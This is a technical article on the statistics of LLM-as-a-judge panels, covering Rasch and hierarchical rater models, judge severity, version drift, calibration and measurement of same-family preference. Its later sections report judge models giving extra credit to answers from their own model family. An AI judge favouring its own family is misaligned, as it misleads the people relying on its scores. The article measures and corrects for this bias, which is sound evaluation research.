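Fit statistics show how consistently a judge's ratings follow the model. For each rating, the analyst subtracts the expected score from the actual score and divides the difference by the model's predicted standard deviation to get a standardized residual. In the three-point example above, the expected score is 1.40 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so a score of 0 gives a standardized residual of −2.3. Outfit is the average of a judge's squared standardized residuals. Infit averages the same squares but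 gives more weight to ratings whose outcome was uncertain.

The weighting makes a large difference near the ceiling. If the lenient judge fails an answer that had a 99% chance of passing, the squared residual is 90, compared with 1 for a verdict that could have gone either way. A few surprising failures can therefore dominate the outfit of a judge who passes nearly everything. Infit reduces the ratio between the two verdicts' contributions from 90 to about 4.

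Both statistics should be close to 1. Higher values indicate erratic ratings, and lower values indicate ratings that vary less than the model predicts, perhaps because a judge avoids the ends of the scale. Researchers commonly accept values between 0.5 and 1.5, though some prefer 0.7 to 1.3.

To test whether a judge favours particular generators, the analyst adds a term φ (phi) for each pair of judge and generator:

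ln [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − β − α + φ − τ(k)

A positive φ means the judge scored the generator higher than expected from the generator's quality and the judge's severity. The software estimates all the other parameters first, then holds them fixed while it estimates φ. Dividing φ by its standard error gives a t statistic, and values beyond ±2 suggest bias.

In the German examination, one rater gave a candidate 12 points when the model predicted 9.1. The estimated bias was 3.57 logits with a standard error of 1.16, so t was 3.1. Of the 611 candidate-rater pairs, though, only 3.9% had t values beyond ±2, about as many as chance would produce. Each pair had just three ratings, so the test could detect only very large biases. In an LLM panel with hundreds of items per pair, it can detect much smaller ones.

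Like the interactions in the Alder and Birch table, the test cannot show which judge is right. The Council of Europe chapter similarly explains that interpreting bias between groups of candidates depends on already knowing whether the groups really differ.

### Judges that discriminate more or less sharply

Severity is the only way in which judges can differ in this model. In practice, some judges separate good answers from bad ones more sharply than others do. A discrimination parameter, a, can represent this:

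ln [P(pass) / P(fail)] = a × (θ − β − α)

Suppose two judges both have a severity of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 1 and the second has a discrimination of 0.25. The first judge passes a good generator (quality 4) 98% of the time and a bad one (quality −4) 2% of the time. The second judge passes them 73% and 27% of the time. The second judge is therefore stricter with the good generator and more lenient with the bad one, so neither judge is stricter overall.

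The ordinary Rasch model would make the less discriminating judge appear biased against good generators and in favour of weak ones. This may apply to the Qwen judge in the MT-Bench matrix, which gave all five generators nearly the same average. A judge that does this will appear to favour whichever generator the others rate lowest, so Qwen's high score for its own model may not reflect self-preference.

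High infit can reveal a blunt judge, because its ratings follow quality less closely than the model expects. It does not correct the scores.

### Several judgments of one answer

A more serious problem for comparing generators is that the standard model treats all ratings as independent once it has accounted for quality, difficulty and severity. If ten judges read an answer in which the generator happened to make a mistake, all ten scores will probably be low. The model counts these scores as ten separate pieces of evidence about the generator, even though they all come from one answer.

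The standard errors are then too small. Suppose a generator answers ten items that it has an even chance of passing. With one judge, the standard error of its estimated quality is 1/√(10 × 0.25), or 0.63 logits. With 100 judges, the formula gives 0.06, although the generator has answered only ten items. Generalizability theory avoids this mistake because it divides the generator-by-item variance by the number of items alone.

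Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, developed the best-known solution. Their model has two stages. In the first, each answer has an "ideal rating", the score that a perfectly reliable and unbiased rater would give. This rating depends on the writer's ability and the item's difficulty. In the second, each rater reports the ideal rating with some error. One parameter describes the rater's tendency to score too high or too low, and another the rater's inconsistency. More raters help establish each answer's ideal rating, but the standard error can never fall below what it would be if all the ideal ratings were known.

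Patz and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated ratings from three raters on five items. For a student of typical ability, the 95% interval was 1.3 logits wide under the standard model and 2.2 under the hierarchical one. The best student's true ability of 6.03 fell within the hierarchical interval, which ran from 1.9 to 6.1, but above the standard interval, which ended at 3.8. The standard model also pulled estimates towards the middle, because it in effect assumes that all raters are equally reliable. Patz and colleagues generated the data with the hierarchical model, which favoured that model in the comparison. The simulation still shows how the standard model can fail when ratings of the same answer depend on each other, which is hard to avoid in a panel.

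They also applied their model to real ratings of mathematics answers from 557 students in Florida. One rater's inconsistency was 0.72 and another's was 0.05, on a scale where 0 means perfect consistency. Severity estimates alone would not have shown this difference. In a separate comparison, Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) found that the hierarchical model consistently outperformed the generalized partial credit model, a common model for multi-point items that has no rater term in its standard form.

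Linacre, who created the many-facet model, replied in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective* (2003) that how ratings should be treated depends on the raters' role. Independent experts with different views of good performance each add information, much as another test item would, whereas additional ratings add nothing to the measurement if raters are scoring machines who should all give the same rating. He concedes that real raters fall in between. He also criticises the hierarchical model for treating raw ratings as evenly spaced, which can place a lenient rater's most likely score above the top of the scale.

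The hierarchical model is better justified for claims about generators. Even if ten judges have ten different kinds of expertise, their ratings do not show how a generator would respond to a prompt it has not answered. A simpler remedy is to add a random term for each combination of generator and item. Neither remedy detects errors that the judges share, since the "ideal" rating is in effect the panel's consensus.

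### More flexible models

The graded response model allows discrimination to vary. It gives the probability of a score of at least k:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b(k))))

Here b(k) is the quality at which the probability of a score of k or more is 50%, and a is the discrimination. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used this model in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* to test whether small changes in a prompt alter a judge's ratings. Seven LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated text and images with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. The researchers let the discrimination and thresholds differ between versions but held the quality of each text or image constant.

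Each judge was assessed on two main measures. The first is how much the spread of quality among items with the same score changes from one prompt version to another, and it should be at most 0.10. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of variance in estimated quality that does not come from estimation error, and it should be at least 0.7. No judge met both standards on every criterion. When judges rated images, marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but the first measure ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. More detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to wording, and a five-point scale was more reliable than a three-point one.

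High marginal reliability here means that a judge gives consistent scores across four readings of the same material. A judge with a stable bias would also have high reliability. Choi and colleagues analysed each judge separately, so their results do not show which judge is stricter. They warn against comparing discriminations and thresholds between judges, because a judge that never uses the lowest scores has fewer thresholds to estimate.

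*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a broader framework based on Bayesian ordered logistic regression, which adds up effects on a logit scale much as the Rasch model does. An analyst can include terms for the judge, the generator, the item, the length of the answer and interactions between them. The analyst can also group judges, for example as humans and LLMs, so that the estimate for a judge with few ratings also draws on ratings from others in its group.

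In one example with two generators, two LLM judges and a human, each LLM judge appears to favour the generator based on the same model as the judge. The uncertainty intervals overlap, however, and Dubois and colleagues say that a firmer conclusion would need more data. In another example, a standard measure of agreement between judges is below zero. Removing each judge's average severity raises it substantially, so the judges had mostly disagreed about how high to score, not about which answers were better. Dubois and colleagues also suggest treating differences of less than about 0.18 logits as negligible, which is useful when thousands of ratings make tiny differences statistically significant.

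All these examples use simulated data, so they show which questions the method can answer but not how real LLM judges behave. The regression with item effects also has no term for the individual answer, so it treats several judges' scores of one answer as independent, as the standard Rasch model does. An analyst could add such a term within the framework.

### What to do when the model does not fit

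When ratings fit poorly, Rasch analysts usually keep the model and look for a fault in the test, whereas most statisticians would choose a better model. Winsteps argues that poorly fitting ratings distort the measurement of the quality being tested. They may reveal something important, such as a wrong scoring key, but they do not belong in the measurement. The mathematical argument for keeping the model is that invariance holds only if the effects are additive. If judges differ in discrimination, "this judge is stricter" may be true for one generator and false for another.

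This approach makes sense while a team is still developing an evaluation. If a judge is erratic or a rubric has a category that nobody uses consistently, the team can replace the judge or rewrite the rubric. A more flexible model might fit the fault and so hide it. Choi and colleagues, for instance, require thresholds to be in order, so their analysis cannot reveal that a judge's use of the categories is disordered.

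The case for a more flexible model is stronger when someone is interpreting the results of a finished evaluation. If judges differ in discrimination, a Rasch analysis will give misleading corrections, and some of those differences will appear as bias. Removing judges that do not fit the model is also risky, because fit depends on the rest of the panel. A judge that correctly identifies a danger the others miss would look erratic. Comparing the generators' ranking under both kinds of model shows whether the choice of model matters.

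### Two applications to LLM ratings

Two studies from 2026 fitted the Rasch model to ratings by LLMs. Both treated individual texts as the object of measurement, so they test the model's diagnostics but do not compare generators.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, rate social media comments written by people. The comments came from a collection that 11,143 human annotators had already rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values from the human ratings, then estimated where each LLM stood on that scale. All nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median human. (In their model, a "severe" rater is one who is reluctant to call a comment hateful,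 which is the opposite of a strict safety judge.)

The LLMs' severity varied between questions. Of the 90 interactions between an LLM and a question, 30 were statistically significant. The LLMs were more likely than their overall severity predicted to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. In a separate analysis of 5,990 comments, 82 of 126 interactions between an LLM and the group that a comment targeted were significant. All nine LLMs flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected. Since the human ratings define what to expect, this could reflect a bias in the LLMs, in the human annotators or in both.

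Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the questions. This made four of the nine LLMs significantly less likely to choose more hateful categories. The largest shift was in GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of moving up a category fell by almost half.

The study's most useful result for rubric design is that the thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide were out of order when the LLMs' ratings alone set the scale. This means that some of the five response categories were not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The LLMs still agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement, so high agreement did not mean that the response scale worked as intended. The study used only one English-language collection. It also used a single rating from each LLM per comment, so it cannot separate stable reactions to a comment from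 differences between runs.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, asked whether humans and LLMs find the same texts hard to judge. They used SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 small open-weight LLMs rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues fitted separate Rasch models to the human and LLM ratings, then averaged the absolute differences between actual and expected ratings for each summary and criterion. They called this average residual hardness. It is high when ratings remain hard to predict after the model accounts for the summary's quality and each rater's severity.

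Human and LLM estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their estimates of residual hardness correlated at only 0.15. Between the three human experts and the seven largest LLMs, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for hardness. The LLMs had particular trouble rating consistency with the article. Cong and colleagues classed 75% of those ratings as hard for LLMs and 51% as hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%.

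The low hardness correlation probably overstates the difference between humans and LLMs. An average over a few raters is noisy, and noise lowers correlations. Part of the hardness also came from raters being stricter on some criteria than on others. After Cong and colleagues added a term for this, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.28.

Their results also show why high separation reliability is not evidence of validity. It was 0.95 for the LLM ratings and 0.86 for the human ratings, so the LLM panel distinguished the summaries more precisely. But its measures of the summaries correlated at only 0.37 with those from the human ratings.

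### Compared with a G-study

The Rasch model gives results for particular judges. Unlike a G-study, it can show that one judge is 2 logits stricter than another, identify a judge whose ratings are erratic, adjust the scores of generators that had different judges, and predict how often a judge would pass a generator on an item of known difficulty.

A G-study can predict how precise a comparison would be with more items, more judges or a different panel. The standard Rasch model treats the judges as fixed, so its standard errors do not cover how the ranking might change with new judges. With the MT-Bench data, a standard Rasch analysis would count five judges' scores on 80 questions as 400 independent pieces of evidence about each generator. It could therefore find a clear difference between Gemini and Claude, even though the G-study could not separate them.

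## How large judge severity is and how it changes

Much of the best evidence on judge severity comes from the marking of student essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen score 2,377 essays from two public collections. The first contains 977 practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, with scores from 0 to 1000. The second contains 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a 2012 competition in automated marking, each with independent scores from two trained raters. Every judge scored every essay three times, except one that became unavailable before the English essays were scored. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

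The object of measurement is the single essay, written by a student. The study can therefore show how much judges differ in strictness and how stable that strictness is, but not whether a judge favours a particular generator.

### How far apart the judges are

On the ENEM essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the human average, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below it. This 219-point gap on the same essays is more than a fifth of the scale. The other ten judges fell in between, all below the human average. The human scores come from websites that correct practice essays, with no information about who gave them, so the human average is an uncertain baseline, but this doesn't affect the gap between the judges.

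On each of the four sets of ASAP essays, the two trained human raters' averages differed by 1% of the scale or less, while the averages of the harshest and most lenient LLM judges differed by 15% to 33%. The range is usually wider among 11 judges than between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was 8 to 15 times as large as the humans', although an estimate from two people is very imprecise.

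Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) found a smaller contrast in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*. As in Song and colleagues' study, the texts came from 30 learners of Chinese, but ten LLM judges and two human raters scored them. On the Rasch model's logit scale, where higher values mean stricter judging, the LLM judges ranged from −0.37 for ChatGPT 3.5 to +1.25 for Gemini 2.0. The human raters were at −0.20 and −0.81. Without the two strictest models, Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI o1, the other eight spanned 0.60 logits, almost exactly the gap between the two human raters.

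ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 were about 1.1 points apart on the 0-to-6 scale, or 18% of the scale, which is similar to Sunkavalli's results. The human raters differed by 7% of the scale, more than the ASAP raters did, so how extreme the judges look depends a good deal on which human raters they are compared with. Jiao and colleagues used models that are now old, and in the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), they warn against ranking models on such a small sample.

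Sunkavalli also divided the variance of the ENEM scores into components:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge (severity) | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Replication (the same judge scoring again) | 1,877 | 7.8% |
| Writing prompt | 836 | 3.5% |
| Judge by prompt | 245 | 1.0% |

The severity component raises the minimum detectable difference when different judges score the essays. By the usual formula, if one judge scores two essays on the same prompt once each, the scores must differ by about 203 points to be distinguished from measurement error. If a different judge scores each essay, they must differ by about 272 points.

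Severity's 16.7% share applies to scores on single essays and would be much larger for scores averaged over many essays. Averaging over 100 essays reduces the judge-by-essay variance to about 35 and the replication variance to about 19, but severity stays at 4,048 because it affects every essay alike. This helps to explain why Zhu and colleagues attribute more than 94% of the variance in a generator's MT-Bench score to the judge when one judge scores one answer to each of the 80 questions. Their figure also includes judge-by-generator interaction. If generators had written Sunkavalli's essays, part of the judge-by-essay variance might have been judge-by-generator interaction, which would not have shrunk either.

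### Why agreement with humans does not reveal severity

All 12 judges' ENEM scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores differences in severity because its calculation subtracts each rater's average and divides by each rater's standard deviation. If one judge gives three essays 500, 600 and 700 and another gives them 300, 400 and 500, the correlation is 1. In Sunkavalli's data, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both correlate at 0.53 with the human scores, but their average scores are 149 points apart.

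Severity affects quadratically weighted kappa, the usual measure of agreement in essay marking, because kappa penalises large differences between scores. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.18 to 0.38. But a low kappa can also mean that the judge and the humans disagree about which essays are better, and it does not show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient.

Accuracy can also miss large differences in severity. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 judge designs built on ten models, and each classified between 92.7% and 98.3% of responses correctly. On responses close to the boundary, the rate of lenient verdicts ranged from 0% for three of the models, including GPT-5.5, to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

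Correlations also depend on which people the judge is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for the 1,600 SummEval summaries with scores from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Both groups' combined scores were reliable, so random error by the crowdworkers does not explain the difference. Likewise, the range of 0.47 to 0.56 applies only to the ENEM websites' scores. On the ASAP sets, the best judges' correlations with one trained rater were 0.51 to 0.69, while a second trained rater's correlations with that same rater were 0.62 to 0.77.

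### Strictness that depends on quality

On the ENEM essays, the judges' severity varied with essay quality. They averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. The judges seem to have compressed the scale, which is harder to correct than a constant offset.

Regression to the mean would produce part of this pattern even if the judges made no errors. Human scores contain chance errors, and the essays with the lowest scores include many that a person happened to mark too low. A second rater will tend to score those essays higher and, for the same reason, to score the top essays lower.

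Sunkavalli could check for false compression in the ASAP data because each essay has two human scores. Sunkavalli grouped essays by the first rater's score and then measured how far each judge's score was from the second rater's. The second rater's errors did not affect the grouping, so they could not create false compression.

In two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges still compressed the scale, with median slopes of 14% and 27% of the score range. The effect disappeared in the third set and reversed in the fourth, a set of long narratives, where the judges were relatively generous to the stronger essays. Compression therefore occurs with some kinds of writing but is not a general property of LLM judges, and Sunkavalli treats the ENEM figures as upper limits.

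### Different rubrics and benchmarks

A judge's strictness also depends on its instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric without changing its meaning, the order of the judges from lenient to strict stayed nearly the same. Kendall's tau was 0.89, which for 11 judges means about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges changed places. Rewording the English rubric gave a tau of 0.56, or about 12 changed pairs. The overall spread in strictness was more stable, falling from 33% to 26% of the scale on the one English set tested.

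Larger changes to the rubric had larger effects. Asking for one overall ENEM score instead of five separate ones made some judges stricter and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Severity also did not carry over from one collection to the other. Llama 3.3, the only lenient judge on ENEM, scored the ASAP essays lower than the human raters did, by an average of 19% of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest judge on ENEM, was sixth strictest of 11 on ASAP.

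A judge's strictness can differ between criteria in the same rubric. In *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 conference paper on English writing, an LLM matched a human expert's overall severity but was more lenient about ideas and stricter about language conventions. In Jiao and colleagues' data, DeepSeek V3 was fairly lenient about whether students had completed the task (−0.30 logits) and fairly strict about their use of language (+0.54).

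Zhu and colleagues found that a judge's strictness changed between benchmarks too. They describe Gemini 3 Flash as the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, where generators play a therapist in 50 simulated sessions and receive scores from 1 to 5. The table shows how far Gemini's scores were above or below the average of the five judges, calculated from their published results:

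| Generator | MT-Bench (1–10) | MindEval (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | +1.01 | +0.29 |
| Gemini | +1.13 | +0.06 |
| GPT | +0.99 | +0.02 |
| Llama | +0.72 | −0.40 |
| Qwen | +0.03 | −0.79 |
| Average | +0.77 | −0.16 |

The reversal is smaller than it seems, because on MindEval Gemini was only the third strictest of the five judges on average, after Claude and GPT, and it was strict only with the two weakest generators. On both benchmarks, it separated strong generators from weak ones more sharply than the panel did. The average severity of such a judge depends on which generators are included.

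### New versions of a judge

A new version of a judge can be much stricter or more lenient than the old one. Sunkavalli measured five such changes on the ENEM essays:

| Old and new judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

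All five changes were larger than chance would produce. Kappa clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same while severity shifted. The judges ran on a commercial platform, so some of the shifts may come from changes in the platform's software rather than in the models.

Zhang and Yang (2026) avoided that uncertainty in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by fixing the exact version of each model in three open-weight pairs. The judges scored proposals for machine-learning research. Qwen 3.6 was 0.33 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. In a separate test through a commercial service, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4. Newer judges are therefore not always harsher, although developers of automated research systems often assume they are. Severity may still follow a trend on particular tasks. Across 33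 models, Sachdeva and Boudol found that more capable ones were less ready to flag comments as hateful, with a correlation of 0.52.

Average severity can also hide important problems that subtracting an offset cannot correct. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 with the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient with the strongest third, so the overall shift was only 0.11. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each one.

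Replacing the judge with a new version changed 37% to 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30%. Much of this turnover would have happened anyway, because a judge also ranks proposals differently when it scores them twice. The new version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma.

### Calibration and monitoring

After the pre-registered analyses, Sunkavalli tested the simplest remedy for severity, which is to find a judge's average difference from human scores on a few essays and subtract it from the judge's later scores. Before calibration, the judges' root-mean-square error on new essays was 191 points. It fell to 167 with calibration on 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so the first 10 essays gave about three-quarters of the improvement seen with 100. Linear equating, which also stretches or shrinks the judge's scale, reduced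 the error to 154 with 100 essays.

Most of the error remained because the judges disagree with the human scores about particular essays, and part of that disagreement comes from errors in the human scores. Removing the average bias barely changes Llama 3.3's published error, from 183 points to about 180, the highest corrected error of the 12 judges. It reduces the error of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest judge, from 243 points to about 153, the lowest of the 12. A low average score is therefore a poor reason to reject a judge that can be calibrated.

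Calibration helped most at a pass mark of 600 points. Before calibration, 56% of all essays had a passing human score but a failing score from Amazon's Nova Lite. Calibration on 100 essays cut this share to 10% but raised the share that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified 26% of essays.

Scoring a small set of fixed essays can also show that a judge's version has changed. Sunkavalli had the old and new versions score the same 20 essays three times each and applied a paired t-test to the differences. The test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four version changes, but it often missed the fifth, a 19-point change that needed about 100 essays. The standard deviation of the differences was 47 to 104 points, so their average over 20 essays has a standard error of 11 to 23 points.

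Twenty essays are enough to detect only a large shift at a known date. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied the harder case in which a judge may change without notice while the product it scores is also changing. In Li's method, the current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of human-labeled answers. Changes in the product cannot affect these answers, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. In one test, a new judge version raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected this change in 7% of simulated runs with 50 fixed answers and infrequent checks. With 200 answers and more frequent checks, it detected the change in every run for assistant replies and in 83% of runs for summaries.

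Continuous monitoring also needs a test designed for repeated checks. When Li ran an ordinary significance test after every new score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs without a change.

### When severity matters

Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity changes which judges appear to agree best with humans. The correction swapped 16 pairs of judges in the ranking by kappa, but the largest reversal was 0.029, below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. This makes a large reversal unlikely but does not exclude smaller ones, and 0.107 is a demanding threshold when all 12 judges' kappa values lie within 0.20 of each other. The test ranked judges, so its result does not apply to rankings of generators.

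A constant offset cancels out of comparisons between generators in a crossed design. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark scored by three LLM judges, concludes for this reason that the offset between its judges and human raters does not affect its rankings.

The offset does not cancel if different judges score different generators, a problem that *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also warns about. On the ENEM scale, two equally good generators could be 219 points apart because one company used Llama 3.3 as the judge and the other used Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could be 133 points apart if both companies used Claude Sonnet but one tested its generator before the update to version 4.6 and the other tested after it.

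Severity also matters whenever a generator has to reach a fixed standard, and in safety evaluations much of a judge's severity depends on the rubric. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four judges a strict and a lenient version of a safety rubric. Switching from the strict version to the lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts, nearly always from unsafe to safe. A published safety rate therefore needs to come with the rubric and the judge's name and version.

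Using the same judges for every generator removes only the constant part of severity. On MindEval, the five judges together put Claude 1.95 points ahead of Qwen, but Gemini alone put it 3.03 points ahead.

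## Separating same-family preference from generator quality

A judge may score its own family highest because it is biased or because that family is the best. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier studies for confusing the two. Newer studies disagree about the size of the bias partly because they adjust for quality in different ways. They also differ in whether they measure self-preference, which is extra credit for the judge model's own answers, or same-family preference, which also covers its sibling models.

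### Comparing scores or comparing judges

Suppose four families each supply one judge and one generator, and every judge scores every generator. In the G-study notation, a judge's average score for a generator is μ + g + j + gj, where μ is the grand mean, g is the generator's quality, j is the judge's severity, and gj is the interaction between them. The g, j and gj terms each sum to zero.

The obvious measure of preference is a judge's score for its own family minus its average score for the other three. The same judge gives all the scores, so j cancels, but quality does not. If the family's own quality is g, the other three average −g/3, and the gap is g + g/3 = 4g/3. The same arithmetic applies to the interaction, so this measure equals:

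4/3 × (g + gj)

A strong family therefore makes its judge look biased, and a weak family can hide a real bias.

The alternative is to keep the generator the same and compare judges. The score from the family's own judge, minus the average score from the other three judges, equals:

4/3 × (j + gj)

Comparing the judges cancels out generator quality because all four scored the same answers. Judge severity still affects the comparison, so with pointwise scores the analyst has to subtract it too. In a balanced pairwise design, every judge's average is 0.5, so the severity term j is zero and the comparison isolates the judge-by-generator interaction.

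### Four families in pairwise comparisons

Awuni and colleagues derived this result for pairwise panels and tested it on Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge saw a sibling model's answers instead of its own. A family's support is the share of comparisons it wins, with ties counted as half a win.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% support and the other families 46.0% on average, an apparent preference of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%, so it looked neutral. But the other three judges gave Qwen 54.4% and Yi 42.1%. Both families received about 7.6 points more from their own judge than from the rest of the panel.

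| Family | Obvious measure (points) | Part due to quality | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +16.0 | +8.4 | +7.6 |
| Gemma | +5.8 | −2.6 | +8.4 |
| Llama | +5.7 | +2.3 | +3.4 |
| Yi | −0.4 | −8.0 | +7.6 |

The obvious measure of same-family preference correlates at 0.95 with the families' estimated ability, so it mostly measures generator quality. After the correction for quality, the correlation is −0.24. The average same-family lift is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

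A family's lift depends on the other judges' preferences as well as its own judge's. Support is zero-sum, so a judge that favours its own family gives less support to the others. If three judges each moved 5 points to their own families, taking them equally from the other three families, the fourth family would show a lift of 1.7 points even if its own judge were neutral. This matters most for Llama, which has the smallest lift.

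Awuni and colleagues also checked the result against human judgments. Three researchers labelled 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. One researcher failed quality criteria fixed in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 could be matched to verdicts from all four judges. On these pairs, the effect of a shared family was 0.370 in log-odds when the statistical model left out the human label and 0.382 when it included it.

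This check is weak because controlling for quality could hardly have lowered the estimate, however good the labels were. All four judges evaluated every pair, so quality was already unrelated to whether a judge shared the candidate's family. A more informative test would compare how often people agree with a family's own judge and how often they agree with the other three.

Predictability, by contrast, varies between judges reading the same answer. Language models assign a probability to each token, or piece of text, and the judges gave tokens in same-family answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. Adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the effect of a shared family from 0.299 to 0.116, or by 61%. Judges may favour familiar text, but a family's style could also make its text both more predictable and, in the judge's view, better, so the 61% does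 not establish how much of the effect predictability causes. The measurement covers only the first 400 characters of each answer.

Answer order also had a large effect. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% when Gemma was the judge. A judge that picks a given answer with probability p in either order contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%, so chance alone cannot explain rates above that. Awuni and colleagues counted contradictory verdicts as ties, which removes the order effect but also dilutes any family preference in those pairs. The lift is 21.1 points in the consistent pairs alone, but that subset contains many more verdicts from Qwen than from Gemma, and the figure is not a corrected estimate.

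The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Across 72 variations of the analysis, the average lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing Qwen as a judge lowered the average from 6.7 to 3.7 points. A repeat with smaller, unquantized judges gave 6.6 points, but the intervals for Qwen and Llama reached zero. The study used only open-ended English prompts and open-weight models, so it does not show how the closed models used on many panels behave.

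### The five-by-five matrix again

The MT-Bench matrix from Zhu and colleagues contains pointwise scores, so measuring same-family preference requires removing the effects of both generator quality and judge severity. The GPT judge's scores are 0.83 points lower than the other four judges' on average. But it gave GPT 8.67, only 0.06 points below the other judges' average of 8.73, so 8.67 is a high score given its severity.

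Zhu and colleagues noted that Qwen tied for first when it was the judge but came last overall. They did not estimate preferences from the matrix, so the figures below are new calculations from their published averages.

| Judge | Own score minus its other scores | Quality and severity removed | Slope also fitted | Slope fitted without own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.11 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
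| GPT | 1.40 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Claude | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Llama | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Qwen | 0.08 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The Qwen judge gives every generator about 8, so neither measure of its preference for itself describes it well. That preference is almost zero by the obvious measure, but by far the largest of any judge once generator quality and judge severity are removed.

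Giving each judge its own slope helps separate same-family preference from generator quality. The slope is how much a judge's score rises when a generator's average across the panel rises by one point. It is 1.63 for Claude, 1.61 for Gemini, 1.43 for GPT, 0.34 for Llama and −0.01 for Qwen. These differences account for 93% of the interaction sum of squares in the matrix. So nearly all of the apparent preference of particular judges for particular generators arises because some judges separate good generators from bad ones more sharply than others do. With these slopes in the model, four of the five same-family preferences shrink to less than 0.1.

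The slope can also absorb a real preference. The Qwen judge's high score for Qwen, the weakest generator, helps to flatten that judge's line. To avoid this, the last column estimates quality from only the 20 cells in which no model judges itself, and fits each judge's line to its scores for the other four generators. The line then predicts the judge's score for its own model. This gives a preference of 0.29 for the Qwen judge, but the prediction requires extending the line far below the quality of the four generators used to fit it.

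GPT's same-family preference is positive in both versions, at 0.40 and 0.73. However, the 0.73 comes from a line fitted to only four points, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.7, even without counting the error in the quality estimates.

The preferences also change with the benchmark. On MindEval, where simulated therapy sessions are scored from 1 to 5, the same method gives a preference of −0.01 for GPT and 1.16 for Claude. The Claude judge gave Claude 4.84 and no other generator more than 3.39. We cannot tell from the matrix whether that lead is favouritism or whether the Claude judge detected something in Claude's sessions that most of the panel missed.

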